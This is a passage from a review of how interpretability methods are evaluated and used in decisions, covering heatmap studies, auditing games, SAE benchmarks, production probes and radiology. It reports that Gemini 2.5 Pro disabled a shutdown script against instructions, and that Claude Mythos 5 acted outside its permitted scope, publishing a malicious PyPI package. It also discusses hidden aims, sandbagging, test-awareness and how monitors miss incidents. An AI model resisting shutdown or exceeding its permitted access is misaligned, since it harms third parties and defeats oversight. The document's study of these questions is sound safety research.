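explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

For the first score, people predict what a model will do on new inputs. For the second, they try to repair a model's errors.

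Suppose 12 of 20 engineers repair a fault with the help of a heatmap and 9 of 20 repair it without any help. The debugging utility is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If 13 of 20 succeed with only the misclassified images, the heatmap is 0.05 worse than this simpler aid. Both formulas compare an explanation with no help at all, so a positive score does not show that the explanation is better than the best alternative.

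Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring how long people take and whether different people interpret an explanation the same way. They warn that such studies are expensive and that the result depends on who takes part. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may confuse a doctor.

### Predicting what a filter responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well feature visualisation helps people predict activations inside the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants looked at reference images for one of the network's filters, then tried to pick which of two new photographs activates that filter strongly.

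With no reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images from feature visualisation, and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activate the filter. The explanation utility of the synthetic images is therefore about 0.32 compared with no images, but −0.10 compared with photographs, which are also easier to obtain. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster when they saw photographs.

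A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result (91% against 72%). Experts did no better than lay people, and filters that researchers picked for clarity were not significantly easier than random ones.

These figures are close to the best case, because one photograph in each pair activated the filter very strongly and the other very weakly. Photographs may also have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test consists of photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that users mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour, but synthetic images might be better for finding a flaw that no image in the dataset triggers.

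### Planted triggers in image classifiers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by planting 12 flaws, called trojans, in a photograph classifier. Each trojan linked a trigger to a wrong answer. For example, the network learned to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". Four triggers were small patches pasted into an image, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects.

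Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, checking whether the heatmaps highlighted it. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that search for inputs that produce a given answer. The methods had full access to the network but no images containing the planted triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

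Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles. Three of the four best methods came from research on attacking networks, and the fourth was a version of feature visualisation. The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The study compares the methods with one another and with guessing, but not with a simpler aid. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. But they also doubt that failure on 12 multiple-choice questions is strong evidence against a tool.

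### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

The people in that study knew that a trigger existed and had a list of candidates, but engineers checking a new model usually lack both the knowledge and the list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined how much this matters. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They counted a model as flawed if adding this signal to other images made the model assign them to that class more than 85% of the time.

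In their experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for various concepts, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. One of the two groups received a warning about possible false signals. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the model from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

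| Aid | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people without a warning to reject the flawed model, and that only TCAV led people with a warning to reject it. The explanations were of some use to people without a warning, since each lowered their median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and the influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much.

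One reason for the failure is that a heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one. Similarly, TCAV tests only the concepts that a user supplies. Heatmaps can also suggest that a model relies on a tag when it doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For models that relied on the tag, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For models that ignored it, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61.

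*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more optimistic view, arguing that some post hoc methods may reveal unknown false signals. It also proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. However, a difference measured by a computer is weaker evidence that an explanation is useful than a person noticing the false signal.

### Auditing games with language models

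In an auditing game, organisers train a hidden behaviour into a language model and investigators try to find it. Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit the process that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim.

This is good evidence that people can uncover at least some concealed aims. But four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators who could use only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

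AuditBench replaces the human investigators with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This made 56 models in total.

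The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
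| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write varied prompts and don't need access to activations. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone.

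Five tools read or changed activations: two kinds of steering vector, SAEs, the logit lens and an activation verbaliser. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either of two tools that did not use activations.

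The results depend on the agent as well as the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. The honesty vector made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, so these scores are better evidence of how much the tools helped this agent than of what the tools can reveal.

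### Steering and detection against simple baselines

For many tasks, the obvious alternative to interpretability is to prompt the model to do what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with prompting on two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features and generated 144 labelled training texts per concept.

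The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to recognise whether a new text contains the concept. Some of the texts are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. In steering, the model has to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

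3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever scores zero.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
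|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
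| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection seems to come from the feature descriptions, because choosing a feature with labelled texts instead raises the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words does about as well without using the model. Choosing features with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe's results also show that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for steering towards it.

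Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. They matched features with the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept features that were active on most posts with a tag and on few other posts, and that strongly influenced the model's output. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

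This is good evidence that SAEs contain better steering directions than the original comparison found. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which a good feature existed, while Wu and colleagues started with a fixed list. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no suitable feature. The new procedure also requires labelled data, and a main attraction of SAEs is that they can be trained without it.

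Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but this unfairness does not matter to someone who only wants the result. A better argument for steering is that users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The benchmark does not test this because it uses ordinary requests.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes in settings where concepts are hard to detect. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs had also looked promising for identifying false signals and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

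At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which also needed little compute. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs.

Like SAEs, linear probes and differences in means use a model's activations. Where they beat SAEs, the result counts against SAEs but supports the idea that access to a model's internals is useful. Prompting and word counts need no such access, so a win for either also casts doubt on that idea. These tests, like the MIB benchmark, leave open whether SAEs can reveal something unexpected.

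### The dispute over how to measure progress

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team no longer aims mainly to reverse engineer whole networks. The team recommends that researchers measure their progress on a proxy task, meaning a task with a clear result that tracks their actual goal. It also recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only when these have failed.

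The team's best argument is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 working on them and measured success by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions had to be, or for what purpose. The team learned more by testing a falsifiable prediction that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. For the most part, the probes did not work better.

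In a second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction to put first. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown had priority, the model always complied, so a long study of its activations would have been unnecessary.

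Critics reply that this approach selects the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay from 2026, points out that interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods while requiring extra resources. Methods then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay's example is the activation verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

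In a comment on the DeepMind essay, a critic named Richard argues that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years.

The strongest argument on this side is that a task with a known answer tests only for failures somebody has already thought of. The people who judged dog classifiers had the most trouble when they weren't told what to look for. A tool that outperforms others on known concepts may not help with an unknown one, whereas a complete account of a network would include every way it could produce a harmful output.

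The DeepMind essay accepts part of this. It says some researchers should follow their curiosity, though the team disagrees about how many. But it argues that too many already do, because they enjoy such work, and that complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss any serious deception. The essay welcomes complicated methods, including ambitious ones, if they do better on a good task.

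Some researchers combine the two approaches. The DeepMind essay describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores a puzzling behaviour freely and uses a measurable task mainly as a final check. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also considers it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of SAEs, as long as nobody treats hope for those versions as evidence that current ones work well.

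The evidence for the pragmatic side is much stronger when the task is choosing a tool for a known problem. The objection about unknown failures is harder to answer. Auditing games partly address it, because the organisers know the flaw but the investigators do not, and ambitious methods can be tested on the same terms as any other. But the organisers still have to think of the flaw and plant it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training they used to plant flaws changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws developed during ordinary training.

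## Which results are relied on in decisions

Companies, doctors and courts have to make decisions before researchers agree on how to explain a network. Many of these decisions need only a weak claim. From weakest to strongest, the three kinds of claim are that information is present, that a component has an effect, and that the network uses a certain mechanism. A company can screen out requests for help with cyberattacks using only the first kind, but it needs much more to rule out a dangerous hidden aim in a new model.

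### Probes that screen requests

Google uses probes in the public versions of its Gemini model to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that informed this decision. The main alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which could double the cost if that model is about as capable as Gemini. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

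The main difficulty is that users often send long prompts, but training a probe on long prompts takes a lot of compute. A probe scores every token and then combines the scores. Suppose it averages them and flags a prompt as an attack when the average is above 0. In a 20-token prompt, ten consecutive tokens describe an attack and score 5 each, and the other ten score −1 each. The average is 2, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same ten tokens appear in a 1,000-token document where every other token scores −1, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses the attack.

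Using the highest single score would catch both attacks, but it would also flag a harmless document in which one stray token scores 5. One of the new probes instead averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while a run with one stray token among harmless ones averages only −0.4. The real probe also weights some tokens more than others.

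Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on long documents, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and attacks from an automated system, none of which they had used in training. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same text, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

A combined system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash, a language model. When 8% of the prompts went to Flash, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

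These tests suit a filter, which only has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, including questions about defending a computer network. A filter can do this whether or not Gemini uses the information that the probe reads. The probes varied a lot from one random seed to another, but Kramár and colleagues took advantage of this by training many probes and keeping those that did best on separate data. However, the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence, so Google cannot rely on them alone.

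Anthropic has developed a similar system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It combines linear probes with separate classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computation. It used a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

Anthropic also monitors for misbehaviour by the models themselves. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. These tools matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough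 to be a primary line of defence.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful chats and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 chat in 10,000 is harmful, a million chats give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 0.94%. A flagged chat is still about 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but a company that banned every flagged user would ban about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. Half of the flags would be right if the probe flagged only about 1 in 10,500 harmless chats.

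The probe is therefore much more useful as a first filter. Suppose a language model then checks the 10,094 flagged chats, and it also detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 100 harmless chats remain flagged, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. The company pays to run the language model on only 1% of the chats, but the two stages together miss about ten harmful chats, compared with five for the probe alone.

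This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, but the same innocent question about computer security might mislead both. Error rates on real traffic are therefore more informative than those on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated prompts when they chose the score at which a probe raises a flag.

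### Activations in release assessments

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes its test results in a system card. Many of the tests put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. These tests are informative only if the model would act the same way outside a test. If a model recognises a test, it might behave better than usual.

Researchers can use activations to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions that represent being in a test, then repeated the tests with those directions suppressed. In some cases, the model misbehaved more often. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes a similar check on Claude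 Mythos Preview, which covered cases where the model recognized a test without saying so.

Whether recognising a test restrains a model's misbehaviour is a causal question, so suppressing that recognition is the right kind of experiment, but the result needs a control. If misbehaviour rises from 1% to 8% of runs, the recognition may have been restraining the model, or the intervention may have disrupted its normal processing. Suppressing random directions of the same size would help to separate these explanations. If misbehaviour stays at 1%, recognising a test may make no difference, or the intervention may have failed to remove the recognition.

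Researchers also use activations to search large numbers of transcripts for possible problems. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and gradient attribution identified those that mattered causally. An active feature with such a label is a good reason to read the transcript, but it is not enough to show that the model was manipulating somebody, since the same feature might be active when the model merely reads about manipulation.

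Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. About four of its roughly fifty pages on alignment discuss the model's internals. These pages are in the part on the assessment's reliability, so their main role is to check the behavioural tests. Anthropic released the model but raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests rather than findings from models' activations.

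The estimate rests on a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which claims, among other things, that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. However, experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones may miss the same problems if both depend on similar tests.

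### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators want to know why it happened. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

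Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation after using several other methods.

The strongest evidence came from rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered information. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed the outside systems' responses to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

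Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. The altered transcripts support this conclusion on their own, and the analysis of activations is at most a further reason to accept it. Anthropic says that analysis "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its internal confidence.

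The investigation led Anthropic to change its pre-release tests, which had not revealed misalignment this severe. In June 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like an earlier model, Opus 4.8, in tests. The new tests include a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside the permitted systems. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

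Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action while the model is running caught them reliably. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the incident as having no real stakes. This is a good reason to develop monitors that read activations, although it does not show that one would have caught this incident.

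Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into both investigations. Such work often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and researchers cannot always rely on its written reasoning to show this.

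### Outside reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

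Interpretability was therefore not the main basis for METR's agreement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not analyse any activations themselves. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

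Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic has since given METR staff much wider access under new terms. It has also agreed to let METR independently investigate the four cybersecurity incidents, with access to transcripts and employees.

OpenAI has given Goodfire, an interpretability company, a formal role in assessing its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announced agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which published Cammarata's essay on neurons. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The agreement shows that OpenAI expects this work to be useful, but it is not a test of Goodfire's methods.

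Goodfire's commercial interests may also have given it less reason to publish bad news about OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks between the two companies about OpenAI possibly acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

### Finding a problem and finding none

Researchers can show that a model has a problem with one well-tested example, but to rule the problem out they would have to check every relevant part of the model and every situation in which the problem might appear. Their tools can also miss what they are looking for, as when an SAE has no feature for a concept.

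The difference can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden aim. It uses a method that would reveal such an aim half the time, and that raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. If the method finds signs of an aim, the probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

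(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%.

A positive result also leaves the company uncertain, but unlike a negative result, it gives researchers something to investigate. They can try to provoke the behaviour in conversation, or suppress the suspicious direction and check whether the behaviour stops.

If the method revealed 95% of hidden aims, finding nothing would be much more reassuring, because the probability that the model has one would fall to about 0.6%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws and counting how many the method finds, as they do in auditing games. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the rate for real flaws remains unknown. The rate is easier to estimate for the probes that screen prompts, because engineers can collect many real and realistic attacks and count how many a probe misses.

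The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely. An analysis of activations that finds no hidden aim supports this claim only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A negative result is most likely to create false confidence if a company reports it without estimating how often the method misses real problems.

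### Heatmaps in radiology

Medical software often shows doctors a heatmap alongside a classifier's prediction. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether seven attribution methods highlight the right part of an image. They compared heatmaps for ten conditions with outlines drawn by radiologists, and had other radiologists mark the same images as a human benchmark.

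Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small or complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also tended to match the outlines better when the classifier was more confident.

The experiment tests whether a heatmap can locate disease, which matters if doctors use heatmaps for that purpose. It does not directly test faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap would score badly if the classifier recognised a collapsed lung by the drainage tube used to treat it.

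Other studies have applied more of the tests that reviews recommend. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021) tested whether eight methods located disease, responded to randomised weights, and gave similar results when researchers retrained a network or used a different architecture. Every method failed at least one test. *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024) found that small changes to an image could worsen a commercial prototype's predictions without affecting the heatmaps.

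For a hospital, it matters more whether doctors make better decisions with heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, whose heatmaps could reveal that it was relying on irrelevant features. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

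| Aid | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased model caused an 11-point drop, and displaying heatmaps reduced that drop by only about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the heatmaps did not reliably protect patients from a bad model, even though that is one of the main reasons for displaying them.

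The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly asks for evidence other than interpretations of a model's workings. In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices from January 2025, it recommends that companies describe the model and its data, measure its performance in relevant groups of patients, and tell users about its limitations. In separate draft guidance from the same month, on AI used to support applications for new drugs, the FDA asks companies to define the exact question the model helps to answer, then provide evidence in proportion to the model's influence and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Neither draft makes a faithful account of a network's internal mechanism a general condition of approval.

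Under US law, explanations can affect whether software is regulated as a medical device. A program that advises health professionals is exempt if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the maker of an X-ray classifier cannot avoid regulation by adding a heatmap.

### Legal rights to an explanation

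Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. It does not cover most medical devices, because the Act classifies them as high-risk under a different list.

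Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing, until December 2027 at the latest, the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. The proposal kept the date for Article 86 but postponed the provision that determines which systems are high-risk. If adopted, it would be unclear how much a person could demand under Article 86 before the postponed rules apply.

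The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a company must explain how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might do this by telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

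A company can check a claim that changing the input data would change a model's output by making the change and running the model again, without knowing how the network works internally. Attribution scores from methods such as SHAP are a riskier basis for such claims. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would help. Even a correct statement about the model may leave out part of the decision, for instance if an employee can overrule the model's output.

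### Claims, evidence and decisions

The table compares what each decision required with the evidence available. The last row describes a suitable way to meet the legal requirement, not a particular company's practice.

| Decision | Claim it needs | Tests of the interpretability result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google screens Gemini prompts with probes | Activations distinguish attacks from harmless requests | Did well on new kinds of prompt and against language models, but did not stop adaptive attackers | A language model checks uncertain cases |
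| Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Analysis of internals checks the behavioural tests, with an unknown rate of missed problems | Behavioural tests, monitoring, experience with earlier models |
| Anthropic attributes the Mythos 5 incident to biased reasoning and recklessness | The model's statements do not fully explain its actions | Weak support from activations | Altered transcripts, written reasoning, follow-up questions |
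| METR agrees that catastrophic risk is low | Current models are unlikely to cause such harm | METR did not analyse activations itself | Mainly the models' limited capabilities |
| A hospital shows doctors heatmaps | Heatmaps help doctors judge predictions | Worse than radiologists at locating disease, with no significant protection against a biased model | Tests of the classifier's accuracy |
| A lender explains a refusal | Different data would have changed the result | The lender changes the data and runs the model again | Records of the rest of the decision process |
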